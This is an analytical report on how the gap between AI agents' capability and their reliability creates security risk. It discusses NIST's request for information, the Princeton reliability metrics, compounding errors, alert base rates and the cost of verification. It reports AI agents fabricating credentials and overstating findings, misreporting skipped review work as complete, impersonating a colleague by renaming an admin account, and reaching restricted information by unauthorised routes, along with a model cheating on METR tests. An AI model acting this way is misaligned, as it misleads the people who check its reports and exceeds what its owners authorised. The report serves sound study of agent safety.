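# The gap between capability and reliability in AI agents as a source of security risk

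## What capability and reliability mean, and why the difference matters for security

In 2025 a group of hackers used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimates that the AI agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. But it also reported login credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

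An AI system may be able to do a task without doing it dependably. This is the capability-reliability gap. It matters for computer security because organisations now give AI agents access to live systems and act on what the agents report.

### Agents, capability and reliability

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or a company's ticketing system. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses much the same definition and limits its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. An agent that misreads an instruction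 may delete a folder, whereas a chatbot that misreads a question only gives a wrong answer.

Capability means what an agent can do. Evaluators usually measure it as an average success rate, or as success in at least one of several tries. Reliability means how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent performs, separately from its average success. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. The first gets six tasks right every time and four wrong every time, while the second gets each task right three times out of five. Both score 60 percent, so they rank equally on average success. But their owner can delegate the six tasks the first agent always gets right and keep the other four, and cannot rely on the second agent for any of the ten.

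In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University draw their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period, under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet apply that definition to agents. It assumes people agree on what counts as failure, but an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe path. It assumes a known range of demands, but an agent may encounter any web page or instruction. It also assumes fixed operating conditions, but the software and data around an agent keep changing. They therefore offer four measurable dimensions as a working substitute, and state that the subject could be divided in other ways.

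Consistency means doing the same thing when nothing has changed. An airline's customer-service agent is inconsistent if it grants three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two. Robustness means continuing to work correctly when a detail that shouldn't matter changes. A travel-booking agent is not robust if it books correctly for "Friday morning" but gets the date wrong for "Friday AM".

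Predictability concerns an agent's stated confidence. It has two parts, and an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a code-reviewing agent gives its warnings 90 percent confidence and 55 percent of them are right, it is badly calibrated. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right results from wrong ones. An agent that gives every warning 70 percent confidence, and is right 70 percent of the time, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its owner cannot use the confidence to pick out the warnings that need a second look.

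Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks the constraints set for it and how bad the consequences are. They imagine two file-management agents that both complete 80 percent of their tasks. One sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted shared documents. Their accuracy is the same, but the second agent is less safe because its errors do more harm.

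Two kinds of false output are common in security work. A fabrication is a result the agent reports that does not exist, such as a credential it never obtained. An overstated finding is a real observation reported as more important or more certain than it is, such as a public document presented as a secret one. Overstated findings can be harder to check. A made-up password fails the first time someone tries it, but recognizing that a genuine document is not secret requires knowing what the public could already see. Neither kind fits neatly into one of the four dimensions. Both are errors that lower accuracy, and they become reliability problems when the agent states them as confidently as its true results.

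### What security protects, and who does the work

Security specialists try to protect three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read information. Integrity means nobody alters data or systems wrongly. Availability means systems work when people need them. An agent can damage all three without anyone attacking it. It might paste customer records into a public support ticket, write a wrong rule into a firewall, or shut down a healthy server it has classed as infected.

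A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. It spends much of its day on alert triage, which means deciding whether an automatic alert is harmless or must go to someone more senior. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and it mainly produces a written list of them. In both kinds of work, other people make decisions based on what the analyst or tester reports, so an agent needs to be right often, and the team also needs to be able to tell its wrong answers from its right ones with a manageable amount of checking.

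### The Princeton argument

The clearest statement that unreliability is itself a security problem came in a reply to a January 2026 request from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which asked developers, users and researchers how to secure AI agents. NIST set aside the flaws that agents share with ordinary software and named three categories of risk that come from the model. The first is attack through data, either poisoned training data or hostile text that the agent reads while working. The second is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. The third is an uncompromised model whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

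NIST's examples of that third category were specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, and the pursuit of misaligned objectives. Both suggest a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues widened the category. They argued that behaving differently each time someone runs it is enough to make an agent a threat, even if its objective isn't wrong.

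Their argument is roughly as follows. An agent that behaves inconsistently will enforce a refund policy or an access rule only some of the time. If its stated confidence does not distinguish its successes from its failures, it will not pass the hard cases to a person, and no one will be watching when it fails. Average accuracy hides both problems and counts a formatting slip and a deleted database as one error each. Greater capability has not removed these faults, since reliability improved much less than accuracy in their tests of 14 models. The usual security frameworks offer limited help because they were written with adversaries in mind.

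Engineers in older fields treat internal failure as a major concern, and the Princeton group borrowed its remedies from them. One car-safety standard covers cases where every component works as designed but the vehicle still does something unsafe. The group wanted organisations to set reliability thresholds that an agent must meet before it leaves a test environment, to repeat the tests regularly because each new version of a model may behave differently, and to collect failure reports as aviation does.

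Most replies to CAISI did not share this emphasis. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) surveyed more than 80 substantive replies and found a consensus that the top threat was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), by NIST staff, found broad agreement that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that established security practice still applies but needs adapting. The Princeton group had expected most replies to concentrate on attacks and backdoors, and the ranking of injection first does not weaken its argument that defending against outsiders leaves a separate source of harm unaddressed.

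### Augmentation and automation

According to the Princeton account, how much reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. In augmentation, a person reviews and approves the output first, as a programmer does with suggested code. In automation, the output takes effect directly, as when an agent manages a database unattended. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person catches many of the failures, but a bad autonomous system, because nobody catches them before they take effect.

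Princeton University researchers thought that agents would probably need between 99.9 and 99.999 percent reliability for autonomous work in critical infrastructure or where public safety is at stake, and they judged in March 2026 that no agent came close. If an agent in a security operations center closes or escalates 1,000 alerts a day with no one checking, it gets 100 wrong each day at 90 percent reliability, one each day at 99.9 percent, and one every hundred days at 99.999 percent.

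The range is a judgement, not a derived result. *New Paper*, the plain-language account by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the slightly different claim that it is the level of *accuracy* at which unreliability would stop mattering, because failures would be rare enough for their unpredictability to be tolerable. They take seriously the possibility that agents will reach that level. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, so a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable, and a straight line through their own reliability scores reaches 100 percent in about three years. They doubt that progress will follow that line, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so that moving from 99 to 99.9 percent takes as much effort as moving from 90 to 99. This is plausible, but they present it only as an expectation and concede that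 time will tell.

The division between augmentation and automation is also less clear in practice. Anthropic (2026), in its reply to CAISI, argued that if a person must approve every action, much of the benefit disappears and the person might as well do the job. It favoured an arrangement in which people set the direction, review results and step in when something goes wrong. Many individual actions then take effect unreviewed, even though a human is formally in charge. Approval protects a system only to the extent that the approver has the time and evidence to notice a mistake. A tired analyst who approves three hundred actions a shift may provide little protection, even though the arrangement counts as augmentation.

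### Three routes from unreliability to harm

The most direct risk is that an agent with real access takes a wrong action, such as deleting the wrong records or cutting off the wrong machine, as agents have already done on live systems. The damage depends on what the agent can reach and whether anyone can undo the action, which is why the Princeton group put special weight on rollback when agents run unattended.

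An agent can also do harm when all it can do is file reports. It might mark a real intrusion as harmless, so that the team stops looking, or invent a vulnerability that someone then spends an afternoon ruling out. An agent can make false claims far faster than people can check them. Human approval, the main safeguard against wrong actions, gives weaker protection against false reports because they mislead the person who is supposed to be checking. When several agents work in sequence, there may be no person checking at all. The next agent then accepts the false output as a premise, and the origin of the error is hard to trace afterwards.

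People can also create security risk more slowly, by mistakenly granting an agent permissions based on capability alone. A manager sees that a new model scores higher than the old one, gives it administrator rights, and drops the approval step. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the score is an average, quite possibly from running each task only once. It doesn't show how the agent behaves on the fifth repetition or how bad its worst failure is. Researchers at Princeton University warned of a version of this problem in routine upgrades, because a more accurate model may be no more consistent than its predecessor, or even less consistent. An organisation can limit this risk by running the same tasks repeatedly and checking how much the results vary before it grants permissions.

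### Where unreliability ends and something else begins

Unreliability differs from an attack, in which an outsider intends harm, and from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its users did not give it. Rabanser and colleagues did not measure either. High reliability scores are not evidence of good aims, since an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while working towards the wrong goal, as Rabanser and colleagues noted.

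Accidental failures and attacks overlap because outsiders can exploit an agent's unreliability. The airline agent, for example, approves a refund three times in five, so a customer with a bad claim can just ask again, without knowing anything about hacking. If the attempts are independent, three requests give him about a 94 percent chance of at least one approval. Anthropic describes a similar overlap in agents that keep a memory between sessions. Such an agent may save a mistaken inference and treat it as fact from then on, and an attacker can plant a false belief the same way. Someone who finds the false entry months later may be unable to tell whether it came from a mistake or an attack.

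Unreliability is even harder to separate from misaligned aims. Anthropic gave three hypothetical cases of agents that stay within their permissions and pursue what the user asked for. One is told to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, and deletes everything in either group when the user meant only the emails in both. Another has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and offer letters that it is allowed to read. The first case looks like an ordinary misunderstanding. The other two do not look like unreliability, because the agent might do the same thing on every run, and it succeeds because it is good at finding methods the user did not specify. More capability can make harms of this kind worse, and better consistency would not help.

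Whether the calendar message is a scope violation, meaning an action outside the systems or task the owner authorised, depends on what the owner intended when granting calendar access. NIST's incident guidance does not settle the question. Following federal law, it defines a cybersecurity incident as something that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". Anthropic pointed out that a properly deployed agent arguably has that authority, and that the agent that inferred salaries did not breach confidentiality in the technical sense, because it had permission to read every document it used. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft made the same complaint about the definition. An organisation that applies the current wording strictly could suffer serious damage from its own agent and have no security incident to report.

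## Theory: compounding errors, rare threats and the cost of checking

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right and never repairs a mistake will finish a 100-step job only about 37 percent of the time, if every step has to be right. A few results like this, most of them simple arithmetic, explain how an agent with a good average score can still be a security risk. They all rest on assumptions that real agents partly break, and how agents break them greatly affects the risk.

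### Errors that compound

If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that N steps in a row succeed is p^N. When p is 0.99, that chance falls below one half by step 69 and to 0.366 by step 100. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models go wrong over long texts, since each new token (a word or piece of a word) could introduce an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the formula is accurate only when errors are independent, which is doubtful for a model because its earlier output is part of the input for each new token.

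The formula also gives reason for optimism about small gains in accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an agent with accuracy p per step can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of finishing without an error falls to s. For an even chance, that is about 7 steps at 90 percent accuracy, 69 at 99 percent and 693 at 99.9 percent. The gain from 99 to 99.9 percent hardly shows on a short test, but it lets the agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of an error-free run.

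Compounding errors can affect short tasks too. *Less Is More* (2026) compared ways of using language models to answer questions about program code. With one model, the agent took an average of 4.8 steps per question, so at 90 percent accuracy per step it would be right only about 60 percent of the time. It was right 25 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for another method using the same model. The study did not isolate compounding as the cause, and it found other faults, such as an agent that got a correct result from a tool and then garbled it in the final answer.

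Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of independence. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and even the best model's accuracy fell from almost perfect on the first turn to below 50 percent within 15 turns. The more errors the researchers then planted in the record of a model's earlier answers, the worse it did on later turns. One mistake therefore made the next more likely, so a formula with a constant p overestimated the models' reliability. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect, so it may matter less for agents built on them.

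Agents sometimes recover from their errors, which counteracts compounding. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of web and desktop tasks, and the agents recovered from 725 of those errors without help. In one run, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake one step later, and went back to the airline's site. Under the simple formula, that run would count as a failure from the moment of the mistake.

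*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to illustrate how much an agent benefits from repairing its errors. At each step, the agent has a 3 percent chance of introducing an error, and an unrepaired error has a 5 percent chance of becoming irreversible. An agent that never repairs errors has about a 10 percent chance of avoiding irreversible failure over 100 steps. If it has a 25 percent chance of repairing an existing error at each step, that rises to about 60 percent. The numbers are invented, but the model shows that two agents equally likely to make errors can have very different chances of avoiding irreversible failure.

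Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. No response in any of the runs removed the error. A study of only failed runs will find few successful repairs, which helps explain why this result looks much worse than Duan's. The percentages are approximate because a single language model instance annotated each run.

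One case from the paper shows why an unrepaired error matters for security. An agent in a simulated software company needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to somebody else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have cleared its false belief but would not have restored the account's original name.

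### One success or every success

When a job needs only one success, the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When every attempt must succeed, it is the chance that all k do, which *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) named pass^k in its tests of customer-service agents. If each attempt independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97 percent, and pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent.

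Evaluators calculate both numbers for each task and then average each one across tasks, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does for agents in business software. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Eight successes in ten runs give 56/252, or 22 percent, for pass^5. Raising 8/10 to the fifth power instead gives 33 percent, but that method overstates the true value on average when there are few runs.

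Raising an agent's average score to the power k gives the wrong pass^k unless every task is equally hard for the agent. Of the two agents described earlier, which both average 60 percent, the one that always succeeds at the same six tasks has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 60 percent. The one with a 60 percent chance at every task has a pass@5 of 99 percent and a pass^5 of 8 percent. Real agents fall somewhere between. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the model GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed a task eight times running only about 2 percent of the time. It actually did so about 25 percent of the time, so it must have got many of the tasks right nearly every time.

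On a common view, an attacker needs only one success in many attempts (pass@k), while a defender must succeed every time (pass^k). *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) describes this as a basic asymmetry. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so they do not need to be expert hackers. An attacker can therefore be better off than a defender even with a far less reliable agent. For example, an attacker's agent that works one time in twenty has a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, while a defender's agent that decides access requests correctly 95 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance of getting 50 of them all right.

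This argument assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. Suppose instead that the defender has a chance d of noticing each failed attempt and shutting the attacker out. An attacker whose attempts each succeed with probability p then gets in before being shut out with probability p/(p + d − pd). For an agent that succeeds 5 percent of the time, this probability is 100 percent when d is zero, 51 percent when d is 5 percent, and 21 percent when d is 20 percent. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time gets in 95 percent of the time when d is 20 percent. So detection hurts an unreliable attacker much more than a reliable one. Detection hurts less if the attacker has a thousand other targets and loses only the one that noticed.

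The cost of failure also matters. An agent that succeeds one time in 20 fails 19 times on average before its first success. If each attempt costs $2 of computing, a success costs only about $40. But if each failure also exposes a server or a secret software flaw worth $5,000, the attacker loses about $95,000 more before succeeding. Failed attempts cost little in mass password guessing but may cost much more in a targeted intrusion.

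An attacker also has to know which attempt worked. Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with tasks such as programming, where a test can identify a correct answer. An attacker can test whether a stolen password works, but has no such test for whether a stolen document is valuable.

An intrusion is also a sequence of stages, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges, reaching other machines, finding the data and taking it out. If an agent has an 80 percent chance at each of five stages and no second try, it gets through all five only 33 percent of the time, so the attacker now needs the kind of reliability that pass^k measures. Three unnoticed tries at each stage would raise this to 96 percent. A defender with a 40 percent chance of noticing something at each stage has a 92 percent chance of noticing at least once. The saying that an attacker needs to be lucky only once therefore applies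 much less well to an intruder who is already inside and has to stay hidden than to one who is still trying to get in.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual claims of attacker advantage, including that attackers can tolerate more failures and rerun their agents cheaply, but reports near-parity in contests where AI agents attack and defend systems at the same time. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), defending agents patched 54.3 percent of vulnerabilities across 23 such contests, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3 percent of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep services running or prevent every intrusion. This is weak evidence of parity because 23 contests could easily be too few to detect a real difference, and because contest rules prevent attackers from choosing a target and waiting.

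Developers seem to give attacking agents more autonomy than defending ones. Of the 35 defensive systems in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), only five reached Level 3 on the survey's autonomy scale, and the survey found that offensive systems were moving towards full autonomy faster. This may be because defenders know they need higher reliability, but it may also be because the offensive agents often ran in sealed test environments, where mistakes do no harm.

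### From a 50 percent horizon to a 99 percent one

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The headline figure uses a 50 percent success rate, which is the easiest to estimate, but a security team would want to know the time horizon at 99 percent.

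Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate an agent's horizon at any success rate from its 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then decays exponentially with task length, and its 50 percent horizon is its half-life. This is the compounding formula with minutes instead of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at success rate s is ln(s)/ln(0.5) times the 50 percent horizon. That multiplier is 0.32 for a success rate of 80 percent and about one sixty-ninth for 99 percent.

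METR's data fitted the constant-failure-rate model reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.25, compared with the model's 0.32, and Ord thought the difference was within the noise. He claimed only that the data gave no good reason to assume anything more complicated than a constant failure rate, not that the rate was exactly constant.

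In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. Every model came out below 1, and most were around 0.6. An agent whose failure rate falls in this way does better on very long tasks than Ord had predicted but worse on short ones, so the horizon at 99 percent shrinks. Here is the difference for an imaginary agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours:

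| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (shape 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90 percent | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99 percent | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9 percent | 83 seconds | 1 second |

METR's own log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord reports that it puts the 99 percent horizon about twenty times higher than the Weibull does. The data don't show which curve is right, because nearly all of the information lies in the middle of the curve. Ord concludes that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

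Failure rates may not even fall during a task. Suppose an agent fails at constant rates of 10 percent an hour on easy tasks and 50 percent an hour on hard ones. Given equal numbers of each, 30 percent of its runs fail in the first hour. Most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so only 24 percent of the survivors fail in the second hour. The overall rate falls only because the mix of tasks has changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual kind of horizon curve can never rule out a failure rate that rises within a task.

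Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks differ. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate, and for five leading models in an earlier release he found evidence against a falling rate. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. His result also needs several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer. For a security team, this means that a 50 percent horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work with a 99 percent success rate. That has to be measured directly, with many runs of short tasks.

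### Rare threats among many alerts

Errors can also be a problem in tasks that take only a single quick decision. If an agent is looking for something rare, nearly all its decisions can be right and most of its reports can still be false.

Suppose a security operations center (SOC) receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from real attacks. Its AI agent flags 99 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. On average it flags 9.9 real alerts and 99.9 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real, is about 9 percent. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem in intrusion detection long before anyone used AI agents for it.

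Catching more attacks hardly improves precision. An agent that flagged all 10 would still have a precision of 9 percent. To reach 50 percent, it would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent, and to reach 90 percent, to about 0.01 percent.

How serious this is depends on how rare real attacks are, and the published figures disagree. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes SOCs that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and cites one study in which nearly 99 percent of alerts were false and industry reports that put the share at 40 to 45 percent. The agent in the example has a precision of 50 percent if 1 alert in 100 is real, and above 99 percent if 55 in 100 are. The higher false-alarm figure comes from a qualitative study of analysts' views, so it may reflect how the work feels more than the true rate.

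The term "false-positive rate" is also ambiguous. It can mean the share of harmless alerts that the agent flags, which is 1 percent in the example, or the share of flagged alerts that are harmless, which is 91 percent. Wei and colleagues use a third definition, calculated on the alerts their system classed as needing no action. A buyer who puts a vendor's figure into the wrong formula can get an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ninety.

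An agent with 9 percent precision can still be useful, because a person can read 110 alerts instead of 10,000. Each of those 110 is about ninety times as likely to be real as an alert picked at random. But if the agent automatically disconnects the machine behind every flagged alert, it will cut off about 100 healthy machines to stop 10 attacks.

One possible fix is to run the agent twice and keep only the alerts it flags both times. If its errors were independent, only about one harmless alert would get through both runs, and precision would rise to about 91 percent. If half of its false alarms recurred on every run, about 50 would get through and precision would be only 16 percent. The second case looks closer to the truth. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83 percent of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected from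 independent runs. Those runs did not involve security alerts, but they suggest that an agent that gets something wrong will often get it wrong again, in which case a second run would not catch the mistake.

### What a check costs

A team has to check the findings an agent reports. If each check takes c minutes and a share q of the findings are true (the precision), the team checks 1/q findings on average for each true one, which takes c/q minutes. With a 30-minute check, that is 37.5 minutes at a precision of 0.8 and 150 minutes at 0.2. The time spent on false findings per true one rises from 7.5 minutes to 120, a sixteenfold increase. At the 9 percent precision in the triage example, the team would spend about five and a half hours checking findings for each real attack it identified.

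Even this is probably too low when findings are mostly false, because a false claim often takes longer to check than a true one. If a vulnerability is real, the tester sees the exploit work and stops. If it isn't, he may try several versions and settings before he gives up. If a true finding takes 10 minutes to confirm and a false one takes an hour to rule out, each true finding takes 25 minutes of checking at a precision of 0.8 and 250 minutes at 0.2.

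The formula also assumes that people check the last finding as carefully as the first, but they may well not. Wei and colleagues mention the breach of the American retailer Target, where real warnings were lost among the noise. Checking is a burden outside security too. Rabanser and colleagues report that unreliability, including the work of verification, was the most common concern about AI in an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people.

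The best way to reduce c is to automate the check. If an agent claims that a certain input crashes a server, a program can send that input to a test copy and see whether it crashes. If the test takes one minute, even a precision of 2 percent means only 50 minutes of machine time per true finding, and no analyst needs to be present. But checking whether an administrator's login at 3 a.m. was part of an agreed repair requires someone who knows the organisation and who may have to telephone the administrator.

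Even when an automated test proves that a flaw exists, the flaw's importance usually remains a matter of judgement. For example, a proof of concept may crash a program only under settings that nobody uses, in which case the finding is overstated even though the crash is real.

Having a second agent do the checking costs less than using a person, but it is much weaker than a real test because the checker often relies on the same information as the agent it checks. In one result that Wang and colleagues collect, coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, they claimed to have done the whole review or didn't mention the gap. In another result, agents pointed out an explicit tool error in 91 percent of trials, but in only 59 percent did they point out a plausible wrong value, the kind of error an analyst most needs help with.

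Checking also takes less time per true finding when an agent's confidence distinguishes its good findings from its bad ones. Suppose an agent reports 100 findings, half of them true, and each takes 30 minutes to check. If its confidence scores are uninformative, the team spends an hour for each true finding. If the scores divide the findings into 50 that are 90 percent true and 50 that are 10 percent true, each true finding takes 33 minutes in the better half and five hours in the worse half. The team can start with the better half and then decide whether to check the rest. This requires the agent to say when it is unsure.

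### Why models fabricate

Language models often guess when they are unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward them for guessing. In early training, a model learns to produce text like the text it has read. Some facts, such as the name of a particular company's backup server, follow no pattern, so the model can't use other text to tell the true name from a plausible false one. A model that can't separate true statements from false ones will produce some false ones, which the paper treats as an ordinary classification error.

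The other part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 10 percent chance of being right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model scores better if it always guesses. Developers who select models by test score therefore end up with good guessers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds right-or-wrong grading in many of the best-known tests, including SWE-bench, which measures how well models repair software.

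Kalai and colleagues would rather change the scoring of the main tests than add new tests for fabrication, because developers would keep optimising for the main ones. Suppose, for example, that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and abstaining scores zero. If a model is right with probability x, its expected score from answering is x − 3(1 − x), which is positive only if x is above 75 percent. Below that, it should abstain.

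Better grading may not be enough, for several reasons. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* holds that grading amplifies a baseline of error that would exist anyway. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger claim, a proof that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often a model will be wrong, and its definition of failure seems to include an honest "I don't know". The same paper describes a more practical concern. Human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to tell people what they want to hear, and new rules for scoring tests would not stop that. However, the paper also cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, the models have some information about their own uncertainty,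 and better incentives could get them to report it.

The theory also fits agents less well than it fits exam questions. A model that does not know a server's name has to guess or abstain, but an agent can often look it up. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record usually already contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it. That looks more like a failure to check than an uninformed guess, although an agent rewarded for finishing would have little reason to check. Some false results do not come from the model. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one collection, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

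It would also be wrong to train security agents never to guess. An agent that reports only what it is at least 75 percent sure of will have high precision but may miss a serious intrusion. If a missed attack costs a thousand times as much as a wasted check, an analyst would want to hear about a suspicion that is 5 percent likely to be correct. But she needs the agent to state that probability, because if the suspicion is worded as confidently as a confirmed intrusion, she cannot tell which to investigate first.

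## Repeated-run benchmarks: has reliability risen with capability?

Since early 2024, AI agents have become far more accurate and better at following rules, but only slightly better at getting the same result when they repeat a task. The most detailed evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested agents built on 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026), and ran every task five times. METR's time-horizon measurements are more encouraging, although cheating by a recent model has made them harder to interpret.

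### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks, neither of which involves security work. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, and an agent answers them by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys included cancellations that the airline's policy prohibited. Rabanser's group used only the other 26 tasks.

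The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where a model allowed it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, do not let users set the temperature, so they ran on their default settings. Even at zero, agents varied from run to run. A busy server groups requests differently each time, which causes tiny rounding differences in the calculations. One of these can change a word, and the agent may then take a different path.

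To vary the conditions, the researchers then had the language model GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, changed the format of the data, and simulated faults in the agents' tools. After each task, the agent reviewed its own work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety is scored separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results from the two benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku has 17 percent accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, while the top-ranked agent has 75 percent accuracy and a reliability score of 0.87.

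Rabanser and colleagues describe the improvement in reliability over time as moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But the overall reliability score could not have risen as steeply as accuracy, because even Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.92 for robustness, leaving little room for improvement. About three quarters of the difference in overall score between Claude 3 Haiku and the top-ranked agent comes from predictability, where Haiku scored 0.43 and the top-ranked agent 0.84. For consistency, they scored 0.72 and 0.82 respectively.

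### Doing the same task five times

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers take the share p of a task's runs that succeed, calculate (2p − 1)², and average this over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Consistent failure counts the same as consistent success, so a task also scores 1 if all five runs fail.

An earlier draft, which covered 14 models, used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results. The formula divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtracted the result from 1. But it calculated the variance by dividing by one less than the number of runs, instead of the number of runs. With five runs, this made the ratio 1.25 for every mixed task, giving a score of −0.25, which the software raised to zero. The draft's scores of 0.30 to 0.75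 are therefore not comparable with the final scores of 0.55 to 0.87 across the two benchmarks.

On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the three agents with the highest overall reliability all have a consistency score of 0.84. This means that when each agent attempted every question five times, it had both successes and failures on 17 to 25 percent of the questions. The share is 17 percent if the results on all of those questions split three to two, and 25 percent if they all split four to one.

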